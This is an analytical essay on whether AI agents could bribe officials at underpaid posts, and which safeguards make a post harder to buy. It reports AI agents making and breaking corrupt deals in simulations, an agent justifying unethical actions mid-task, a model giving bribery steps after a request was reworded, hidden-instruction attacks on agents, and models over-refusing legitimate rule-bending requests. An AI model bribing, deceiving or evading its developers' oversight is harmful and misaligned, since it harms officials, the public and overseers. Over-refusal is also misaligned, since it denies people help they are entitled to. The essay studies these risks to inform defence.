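|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

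The paper states in one passage that five of the six models began offering favours once the job was paid, but by its own figures, three began then and two were already doing it. A term as manager paid 25 tokens, and each token the manager spent on a reward gave the recipient three. A candidate could promise a voter 15 tokens, deliver them by spending five, and still come out 20 ahead.

The agents fulfilled only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward. Voters broke 39 per cent and managers broke 33 per cent. If voters delivered in all the deals that managers broke, managers rewarded only about a third of the voters who kept their side. As with a bribe, no court would enforce these deals, and the game had no reputation system to take a court's place.

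An assessor can't use these results to estimate how often an AI buyer would pay a customs officer. The researchers ran each version of the game only five times and reported no margins of error, and most of the models were well behind the best available at the time. The researchers also instructed each agent to maximise its own earnings and mentioned that candidates could send private deal messages, without saying that the deals were wrong. The agents were therefore using an option they had been told about.

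In another part of the study, some agents were told that the other players were human. This barely changed how much five of the six models cooperated, which weakly suggests that they might treat people as they treated each other. But a person would have reacted differently to a broken promise, and might have refused to deal again with the agent that broke it.

### Whether a model would be inclined to bribe

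An AI agent could have every ability it needs to bribe an official and still never offer a bribe. The most direct measurement of corrupt behaviour comes from *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), which put AI agents in charge of a government. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, in three invented systems of government labelled communist, socialist and federal. A separate model then checked 28,112 transcript segments for corruption.

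A simulation run counted as "core corruption" if at least one segment contained a serious enough example of bribery, extortion, embezzlement, fraud, favouritism or a few similar abuses. The table gives the percentage of runs that met this definition.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
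| Qwen3.5-2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The rates run from 0 to 100 per cent, but each is based on only eight to 12 runs. Claude's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 per cent, and its rate of 60 per cent with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model was corrupt in every run. The direction of the differences is plausible, but their size is very uncertain.

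The scoring may also make the agents look worse than they were. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156 of them, and one flagged segment was enough to mark the whole run as corrupt. A judge that wrongly flagged one segment in 200 would mark more than half of honest runs as corrupt. When the researchers compared the judge with human readers on 200 segments, the readers agreed with 82 per cent of its flags. The judge also missed about a quarter of the segments that the readers considered corrupt.

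One of the paper's examples of bribery is a passage about black-market fuel syndicates paying off transport officers, but it isn't clear from the passage that any agent gave or took a bribe. An agent may only have described a corrupt world, as a novelist might.

Neither study tested whether an AI system would bribe people. S P and Kumaraguru's agents were the officials, which makes their results more useful to a government thinking of replacing officials with software. Seyedin and colleagues' candidates offered something like bribes, but to other AI agents and for tokens in a game. Both studies suggest that a model's behavior depends heavily on the rules and incentives around it, so good behavior in one setting is weak evidence of good behavior in another.

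### Asking a model for help

A human buyer might ask a commercial model for help with a bribe. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and the training seems to make the models wary of rule-breaking in general. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) collected responses from 18 model versions in seven families to requests for help getting round rules that people had good reason to break. Some of the rules came from an illegitimate authority, some were unjust or absurd, and some had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the argument against the rule but still declined to help.

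The study did not focus on bribery, and models would presumably refuse more often when the rule is sound, such as a ban on importing weapons. But a model that refuses most requests may still be useful to someone who rewords them. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for models in finance, includes requests for help with bribery. In one example, a model began to supply the steps after the request was reworded to look respectable, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

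A model that refuses in conversation may also fail to hold back in the middle of a task. The OpenAI model on Sepolia raised the ethical question unprompted and then justified its own actions. And a criminal group doesn't have to use a careful model. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's tests ran without its commercial safeguards, and anyone who can remove a model's safeguards can run it the same way.

The language of the request may make a small difference. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models to rate how acceptable various acts were in nine languages, ranging from Danish, whose speakers live with little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a lot. When the question was explicit, such as whether an informal payment to an official for a permit is acceptable, the ratings differed between languages no more than they did for ordinary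 moral dilemmas.

Powdthavee then described similar situations without naming the institutional problem. The models' ratings of these situations varied more between languages than their ratings of private dilemmas such as deceiving a friend. When the scenario involved a predatory state, models were more permissive in Hindi and Bengali than in Danish and Japanese. An agent writing to an official in the official's own language might therefore treat a "gift" more leniently than its developer's English-language tests suggest.

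The effect is weak, though. The main comparison Powdthavee had planned, between the explicit and the ambiguous versions, was not statistically significant, and neither was the link with actual differences in governance across all nine languages. Even in the scenario where the languages differed most, the standard deviation was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The models were also rating other people's conduct, and a model that rates a payment as understandable won't necessarily make one.

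### What an AI buyer could do better

An AI agent could hold many conversations at once, in languages that a foreign smuggler doesn't speak, and could wait months for a reply at almost no cost. In principle, this changes the economics of bribing officials from abroad, because a buyer who can't tell which officials are willing could approach more of them.

Each additional official an agent approaches is also another person who might report it. In the following example, which uses invented percentages, 2 per cent of the officials contacted would take the money and deliver, 1 per cent would report the approach to someone able and willing to act, and the rest would do neither.

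| Officials approached | Chance that at least one delivers | Chance that nobody reports it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 90% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 13% | 13% |

With 200 approaches, the agent is almost certain to find a seller and almost as likely to be exposed. If one official in 20 reported the agent, it would have only an 8 per cent chance of making even 50 approaches without being reported. But in a state where nobody acts on reports, the agent could keep asking. Exposure may also deter the agent less than it would deter a person, because the agent can't go to prison.

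Asking more people helps a buyer only when any of them will do. That was true for the Coinbase attackers, but a smuggler may need one particular inspector. An AI buyer looks most plausible in cases like the Coinbase one.

An AI system's knowledge of local languages gives it an advantage over a foreigner with a phrasebook, but probably a smaller one where wages have collapsed. Powdthavee notes that the data used to train models represent languages very unequally. Training data probably include far more Danish than Zande, which is spoken in Western Equatoria. Even a fluent model may not know how people ask for a favour, because an office's practical norms are mostly unwritten and the model would have had few chances to learn them.

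Patience helps with some favours more than others. An AI agent could spend a year cultivating an official before asking him for a permit. Patience would be of little use once a cargo was on the quay, because the port would charge for storage regardless of who the buyer was.

### What it would still lack

An AI buyer faces all the difficulties that make corrupt bargains fail when the parties deal at a distance, and being software makes some of them worse. For example, it could threaten to expose an official who cheats it, but the threat works only if the official expects the AI to keep quiet once he does what it paid for.

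An AI buyer might follow such a policy more consistently than an angry or frightened person would, but the official cannot check the policy and may doubt that the agent will still exist next month.

The prospect of repeat business would also be less attractive. OpenAI and Anthropic took about three months and ten weeks to discover what their agents had done in the incidents of June and July 2026. Suppose an inspector expects an agent to last about three months before its developer finds out and stops it. The monthly chance of continuing is then about two in three, and he can expect two more payments. If he gains $233 from each, they are worth $466, compared with about $2,100 when the chance was 90 per cent. He has correspondingly less reason to keep his word. (This doesn't apply to an agent that works for a smuggling network, since the network would replace it.)

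An official also has to decide whether a stranger's offer is genuine, since it could be a fraud or a police trap like the one the FBI set for the alleged Chinese intelligence officers. If AI agents began sending many such offers, officials would have more reason to ignore all of them, as most people ignore emails about unclaimed inheritances. Early AI buyers might therefore succeed more often than later ones.

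### Whether human helpers would close the gap

Many of these difficulties arise because an AI agent has nobody physically present, but an agent with money could try to hire someone. The barriers AISI described in the financial system were for models without human helpers. A helper could open a bank account, visit the port or hand over papers, and might not know that the client was an AI. Customs brokers already act for importers they have never met and who contact them only by message.

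On this view, an AI agent would need to persuade a broker, who is in business to be hired by strangers, rather than win the trust of a frightened inspector. The inspector would deal with the broker and might never learn that an AI system was involved, so the agent's lack of standing at the port wouldn't matter to him.

Sceptics can reply that the agent would then also have to enforce a bargain with the helper, and would have difficulty finding out whether he had kept it. The agent may also be easier to fool than a human client, as the payments that attackers obtained with hidden instructions suggest. And many people who would photograph a container for $20 would refuse to carry a bribe, so finding plenty of people willing to run errands for AI agents wouldn't prove that intermediaries for corruption were available.

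The sceptics seem right about ordinary helpers, who can meet officials in person but don't have their trust. They are less convincing about an established corrupt broker, who has both access and trust. Where such a broker exists, an AI system with money would be in roughly the same position as a foreign company with no staff in the country. It could probably obtain the routine favours that the broker already sells. Dangerous favours would be much harder to obtain, because the broker would be risking his business and perhaps his freedom for a client he couldn't identify.

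In that arrangement, though, the broker handles most of the bribery, and he could do so equally well for a human client. The AI system supplies the money and the reason for the bribe. For a post like this, it would mainly add to the number of possible customers, which matters most if few people abroad currently have both a reason to bribe the inspector and a way to reach his broker.

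## What makes a post harder to buy

A government or donor that wants to protect a post from bribery can pay the staff, replace them, check their work, hand some of their decisions to software, or get other countries to prosecute whoever bribes the staff. Most that have tried these measures had another aim, such as feeding soldiers or raising tax revenue, so few measured bribery.

### Paying key staff directly

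Before Lebanon's economy collapsed in 2019, an average soldier earned about $800 a month. By 2023 his pay was worth around $50, according to L'Orient Today. That January the United States and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced that every eligible soldier and police officer would receive $100 a month for six months. The total cost would be $72 million, enough for 120,000 people. According to UNDP's *The United States Announces Rollout of the LAF/ISF Livelihood Support Program* (2023), a financial company would hand out the money and an outside agency would monitor the payments.

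Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the stipends affected bribery. The army's payments lasted only from June to November 2023, after which the United States extended them for one month. A 33-year-old member of the army told Asharq Al-Awsat that at the end of December he had received his $90 salary, but neither the American $100 nor a $79 supplement that the government owed him. He had taken a second job, which the army would once have punished but now ignored. Qatar was due to pay the $100 for two months from February.

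The reservation bribe formula suggests that the six-month limit matters a great deal. The port inspector with no side income, who earned $40 and could have earned $60 elsewhere, would accept any bribe. Six payments of $100 don't change that, because he would still be $300 better off if his superiors dismissed him. If he could count on the $100 for five years, his reservation bribe for a routine favour would rise to $567. A donor who renews a stipend a month at a time may spend nearly as much as one who promises it for years, but get much less protection.

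Donors have since supported Lebanon's army over longer periods, partly in kind. UNDP's *Support to the Livelihood "Ecosystem" of the LAF* describes a $120 million project that runs from December 2024 to March 2027. The project subsidises half the price of basic foods in 144 army shops and has paid school fees for 618 children with special needs. In October 2026 Germany added €5 million, and UNDP said its non-military help would continue through 2028, according to LBCI's *Germany provides additional €5 million to support Lebanese army through UNDP* (2026). A soldier has more reason to keep his job if he expects to lose cheap food and his child's school place with it, but again nobody seems to have checked whether such soldiers take fewer bribes.

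Paying the staff of one important post is much cheaper than paying a whole security force. At $100 a month each, a force of 120,000 costs $12 million a month, slightly more than South Sudan's entire salary budget. At the same rate, the 16 or so customs inspectors at Toamasina would cost about $19,200 a year, and a donor could add the IT staff for a few thousand more. The difficulty is choosing the right people and making sure that anyone who takes a bribe loses the stipend.

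A donor can also raise officials' take-home pay by stopping their superiors from stealing part of it. In 2009 Afghanistan's interior ministry began paying 53 police officers through their mobile phones instead of in cash. MIT Technology Review's *Cashing Out of Corruption* (2012) reports that many of them thought they had received a raise, because their superiors had been skimming their $200 salaries. An executive at Roshan, the phone company that ran the service, estimated that about 30 per cent had been disappearing. He had a commercial interest in the service, but a UK government case study quotes one policeman who was taking home around $70 more a month, which would be 35 per cent of $200.

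An extra $60 a month over five years would raise the port inspector's reservation bribe for a routine favour by $400, at no cost to the treasury. But his commander would lose that money and might try to get it back. One Afghan commander ordered his officers to hand over their phones and PINs, then tried to collect their salaries himself. In an office organised like a Kinshasa police station, the inspector's commander could instead raise the quota.

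The ministry was slow to extend the scheme. In 2014 it still paid 18 per cent of the police through "trusted agents" who carried cash. John Sopko, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, warned that up to $45 million was at risk that year as a result, about 9 per cent of all police salary funds, according to Government Executive's *Program to Pay Afghan Police Through Mobile Money Transfers Could Curb Corruption* (2014). If those officers earned the average wage, agents were carrying about $90 million, which would mean he thought up to half of it could go missing.

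Skimming was much rarer among Afghan teachers. Blumenstock, Callen and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Fragile States*, ran a randomised trial of mobile pay with about 34,000 education employees in three provinces. Before the change, employees were losing less than 0.5 per cent of their salaries to whoever handed over the cash. (A police commander can order and threaten his men in a way that a paymaster visiting a school can't, which may explain the difference.)

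The trial's main benefit was more punctual pay. In the areas that switched first, the share of employees whose pay was held up in the Kabul ministries fell from 45.7 to 13.7 per cent after a year. It also fell in the comparison areas, from 41.7 to 27.6 per cent, so the reform itself accounts for perhaps 18 points of the 32-point drop. Local delays grew at first because the phone company lacked staff to turn mobile money into cash. By the second year they were well down in cities but still high in the countryside, where many border posts are. Blumenstock and colleagues did not measure bribery.

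Donors can also do harm by checking a payroll too strictly. When Afghan police records did not match the number of men officials could find, donors stopped paying 30,000 officers for months, according to WRAL's *30,000 Afghan Police Officers, on Front Line of War, Are Denied Pay*. The interior ministry's finance chief said these men were fighting on the front line. Some of the names may have been fictitious, but any real officers among them suffered the loss of wages that donor funding is meant to prevent.

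### Replacing the staff

In 2004, a few months after the Rose Revolution, Georgia's government dismissed its entire traffic police, a force of about 16,000 officers by the usual count that was notorious for extortion. It recruited a smaller patrol force at several times the old pay, and sent undercover officers to break traffic rules and see whether the recruits would take money. In surveys a few years later, hardly any Georgians reported paying bribes to the road police.

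Because the government changed the people, their pay and their risk of being caught at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed. Ghana, which only raised police pay, and Tanzania, which only cut its customs staff, had worse results. Perhaps the measures work only together, but the three countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

A state that can't pay its present staff can hardly offer new recruits several times as much. If it dismisses everyone and hires replacements at the collapsed wage, it will attract people who expect to live on bribes, as under Besley and McLaren's capitulation wage. It would also owe back pay to thousands of angry former officials, some of them armed. Replacing the staff of a single port is more realistic, especially if a donor guarantees the new salaries, though someone would still have to test the new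 staff, as undercover officers did in Georgia.

### Checking the work

Olken ran the best-known test of auditing in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Villages normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for some to be told before building began that they would certainly be audited. Afterwards, his engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what each road should have cost. In villages that expected an audit, about 19 per cent of spending had gone missing, compared with about 28 per cent elsewhere. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves made little difference on average.

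Even when an audit was certain, about two-thirds of the theft remained. Auditors mostly found faults in procedure and seldom had enough evidence to prosecute anyone, so punishment was far from certain. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, which an auditor would find harder to call theft.

A border post is harder to audit than a road. An engineer can dig up a road years later, but once a container has left the port unopened, an auditor may have nothing to examine. A second team could open a few cleared containers at random before they leave. That would catch false clearances that a paper audit would miss, provided the inspectors couldn't find out in advance which containers the team would choose.

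In Madagascar, customs managers tried giving inspectors better information. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) studied two versions in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* In the first, the risk-assessment company GasyNet sent inspectors a detailed report on what the goods in some high-risk declarations should have cost. Inspectors who received the report were 21.7 percentage points more likely to record fraud, and the tax collected rose by 5.2 percentage points.

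That is a modest gain, given how much importers were hiding. They declared values 37 per cent below GasyNet's on average, so an inspector who applied GasyNet's figure in full would have raised the taxable value by around 59 per cent. Inspectors also made smaller corrections to declarations with more than $10,000 in tax at stake, and cleared them faster than similarly undervalued ones with less at stake. An honest inspector would have made larger corrections to the high-tax declarations and taken longer to clear them.

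The second version was a randomised trial between October 2018 and February 2019. Customs' own risk unit wrote detailed comments on some high-risk declarations and tagged others for later monitoring. Where GasyNet had given no advice, the comments raised reported fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax by one point. Only comments with specific figures or references to earlier transactions helped. The tags led inspectors to scan more cargo but not to find more fraud or collect more tax.

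The tags' failure is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to protect a post through monitoring. Chalendard and colleagues point out that the trial followed strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected new bosses who wouldn't follow up. Few inspectors believed that anyone punished misconduct, and only 13 per cent thought that promotions went to those who deserved them. Under those conditions, inspectors knew from a tag that somebody might look at their work, but had little reason to fear the consequences.

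Better information can also lead to larger bribes, because an inspector who knows that a cargo is undervalued can demand more to ignore it. Some traders complained that a few inspectors used the trial to ask for larger bribes. Chalendard and colleagues could not measure extortion directly, but their interviews with businesses suggested that it had not become widespread.

Moving inspectors between posts would make it harder for them to build trust with brokers. At Toamasina, inspectors who had been at the port longer were more likely to take part in the steering scheme, and so were brokers based in the city, according to the World Bank. But rotation also lowers the smallest bribe an inspector will accept, because he expects to keep a lucrative post for less time. A government could avoid some of this by rotating inspectors between equally good posts, so that an honest one doesn't lose income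 when he moves.

All these checks work only if a superior acts on the results. The managers who reformed Madagascar's customs faced strikes, personal threats and pressure from politically connected firms. The World Bank researchers who worked with them say that reformers need protection from retaliation. They also warn that inspectors under pressure to find fraud tend to target traders without connections, so the number of cases can rise while the worst offenders carry on.

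### Software in place of officials

Software has no living expenses to cover with bribes, and officials who never meet the public have fewer chances to ask for them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister for public procurement to Diella, an AI system that had started as an assistant on a government website. He promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. There seems to be no independent measurement of its effect on bribery.

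Critics of such schemes reply that whoever controls the system becomes the new gatekeeper. Albania's state IT agency developed Diella with Microsoft, and people still write the tender rules, supply the documents and maintain the software. A bidder who once had to bribe a procurement committee might now need to bribe only one of these people, just as brokers in Toamasina needed someone in IT. The bidder might also avoid bribery by hiding instructions to the AI in a bid, as attackers have done in web pages to trick AI agents.

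In 2009 Uganda bought a payroll system for $4.4 million from FreeBalance, a Canadian firm that also lists South Sudan as a client. The government wanted to remove "ghost" workers, fictitious employees whose salaries somebody else collects, and said the system would end corruption by reducing contact between people. According to Masaba's *Deleted*, the officials who had run the old procedures took control of the new system. Five years later the government let 167 local governments run their own payrolls, so many more officials could change a teacher's bank details or mark him as dead.

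Masaba describes a primary teacher who took sick leave in 2018 and found that officials had struck him off for absconding. A local accountant had diverted his salary to a private account, and had done the same to 19 other civil servants. Police arrested the accountant, who was released on bail and transferred to a remote district. In another case, an audit found that two teachers named Patrick Bagoole were drawing pay, and officials removed the real one from the payroll.

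Masaba sampled 200 teachers, and 170 said that they or a colleague had missed salaries. This can't be a national rate, because he found many of the teachers through their union, which they had approached about a problem at work, and because several of them could have been counting the same unpaid teacher. But a parliamentary committee also found deliberate deletions, some made to sabotage teachers who had complained.

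Such deletions could make bribery easier elsewhere in the government. An inspector who refuses to do his superior's friends a favour already risks dismissal. If somebody can also quietly remove him from the payroll, the added threat lowers the bribe he would accept. To limit this danger, a separate office could ask the employee to confirm every payroll change and could keep its own record, as GasyNet did with customs declarations.

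### Prosecuting the buyer

A prosecutor in the buyer's country might act when an official's superiors won't. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) makes it a crime for American companies and citizens, and for some foreigners, to bribe foreign officials.

A recent case closely resembles the remote buyer with a broker. Between 2013 and 2019, the Scoular Company of Omaha, Nebraska, sent trains of corn and other goods into Mexico, where officials inspected them for soil and other impurities. When inspectors found any, Scoular's customs brokers bribed Mexican officials to let the goods through, at about $2,000 a train, and billed the company for "reinspection fees". The US Department of Justice's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case* puts the bribes at more than $400,000, enough for about 200 trains, and the costs Scoular avoided at more than $6.5 million.

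In July 2026 Scoular agreed to pay about $10.2 million in penalties and forfeiture. This sounds severe, but the company had gained about $6.1 million after the cost of the bribes. A company that cared only about money would have gone ahead unless it expected at least a 60 per cent chance of being caught. (Legal fees, lost customers and the fear of prison for its managers would lower that figure.)

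The US government has also become more selective about which bribes it prosecutes. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in most FCPA enforcement. The Justice Department effectively lifted it on 9 June by issuing its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). A senior official must now approve each new investigation. According to Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause*, prosecutors should give priority to bribes that help cartels, hurt identifiable American companies or threaten national security, including at deep-water ports, and should give less priority to small courtesies. They should also consider whether the official's own country is able and willing to prosecute.

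A $567 payment for a false customs value would probably rank low under these guidelines, while a bribe to release weapons should rank high. Scoular's bribes were fairly small, but without the company's knowledge, some of the money reached people linked to a cartel. A buyer therefore can't be sure that a small bribe will remain a low priority for prosecutors, because he doesn't control what the official does with the money.

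In the second half of 2025, two companies settled FCPA cases and a third was indicted, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Justice Department's list, last updated in July 2026, showed one corporate enforcement action for the year, the Scoular case (McBride, *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*). *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) attributes the weakening of American enforcement to the pause, staff cuts and sanctions reversals.

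Individuals still have reason to worry. On 30 October 2026 Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at an aircraft-maintenance company, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. The charges dated from 2013, but police did not arrest him until May 2026, in Panama, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Anyone considering a bribe today also has to allow for the possibility that a future government may enforce the law more strictly.

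Europe could make up for some of the American retreat. The EU has adopted a new anti-corruption directive, and Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European governments intend to uphold the rules without the United States. But foreign bribery laws do little about a smuggling network whose members already risk prison for what they smuggle.

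Prosecutors can also make the briber and the official distrust each other. Under a Justice Department policy of March 2026, a company that reports its own bribery, cooperates and puts things right can escape prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, though it must give up its gains. The French medical device company Balt was the first to benefit, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The official has no such protection, so he must consider that even a company that got what it paid for may later report him.

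In Lambsdorff and Nell's model, this could make a bribery deal fail. The port inspector in the earlier example kept his promise to a local broker partly because the broker would never inform on him after getting the favour. If the chance of the broker informing rises above about 34 per cent, with everything else the same, the inspector does better to keep the money without doing the favour. This result holds only if a report to American prosecutors puts the inspector's job at risk, which may not be true in a state that has stopped disciplining anyone.

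### When software makes the offer

Foreign bribery laws apply to people and companies, not to AI agents. A manager who tells an agent to bribe an inspector is as guilty as if he had offered the bribe himself. Liability is less clear when an agent offers a bribe on its own initiative to finish a permitted task, because the FCPA requires corrupt intent and prosecutors might find nobody who had it. No court seems to have decided such a case.

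An owner who ignored warnings would be in a weaker position. Under the FCPA, a person who makes a payment through someone else counts as knowing that it is a bribe if he is aware of a high probability that it is. A company that let its agent keep working unsupervised after the agent had offered one official money would have trouble claiming that the next offer was a surprise.

Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 puts more of the burden on companies. It makes a company with business in Britain liable if a person who performs services for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Read literally, "person" excludes software. But an AI agent would probably have to hire a human broker, and the company could be liable for the broker's bribe even if no employee had heard of him. The law has its largest gap when the agent pays the official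 directly, but that bargain is also the most likely to fail.

Payment firms and AI developers could stop some offers before any court got involved. A payment firm could make agents pass the kind of identity check that AISI's models failed, and require the owner's approval before an agent pays anyone new. These measures would stop an agent acting alone, but an owner who wanted the bribe would approve it, and a broker's bill for "reinspection" looks much like any other bill. Developers can train models to refuse and can search records of their agents' actions, though Anthropic and OpenAI took months to notice the incidents of mid-2026. Neither kind of check would stop someone who runs a model on his own computers and already has a bank account. No one has measured how these checks affect bribery.

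### Which safeguards to put first

The effects of pay and checking depend on each other, as the port inspector's case shows. The following table gives his reservation bribes, the smallest he would accept for a routine favour. The stipend is $100 a month for five years, and better checking raises his chance of losing his job over the favour from one in ten to one in two.

| | Neither | Stipend only | Better checking only | Both |
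|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side income | Below zero | $567 | Below zero | $5,100 |
| Side income of $100 a month | $567 | $1,233 | $5,100 | $11,100 |

Checking does not deter an inspector who would be better off without the job, so he needs the stipend first. If he already makes a living from the post, checking raises the bribe needed far more than the stipend does. Real checks will probably do less than the table suggests, since some audits in Indonesia reduced theft by only about a third.

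For a government or donor with little money, a reasonable order is:

| Safeguard | Reservation bribe | People a buyer needs | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent checks, with dismissal for those caught | Rises if staff have something to lose | Rises, since the checkers must also cooperate | Rises |
| 2. Lasting pay for everyone who matters at the post | Rises | No change | Little change |
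| 3. New staff on higher pay | Rises | Little change | Rises while newcomers distrust each other |
| 4. Foreign prosecution of buyers | Little change | No change | Rises, mostly for companies |
| 5. Better information for inspectors | Rises slightly | No change | Rises slightly |
| 6. Checks by payment firms and AI developers | No change | No change | Rises for some AI buyers |
| 7. Software that replaces officials | Depends on who controls it | May fall to one | Rises only if someone else keeps the records |

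Independent checks rank first because no other measure here can raise all three. But where staff have no reason to keep their jobs, lasting pay has to come first. Hiring new staff on higher pay might protect a post better than either measure, as Georgia's experience suggests, but few bankrupt states could afford it. Software ranks last because it can reduce the number of people a buyer has to bribe, while the other measures at worst waste money.

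The independent checker can be based in another country and paid by it. Customs officers in the country where a cargo arrives already record what they receive. If they regularly compared those records with the departing port's clearances and opened a few containers at random, the unpaid inspector's superiors in the bankrupt state would have no power over the result.
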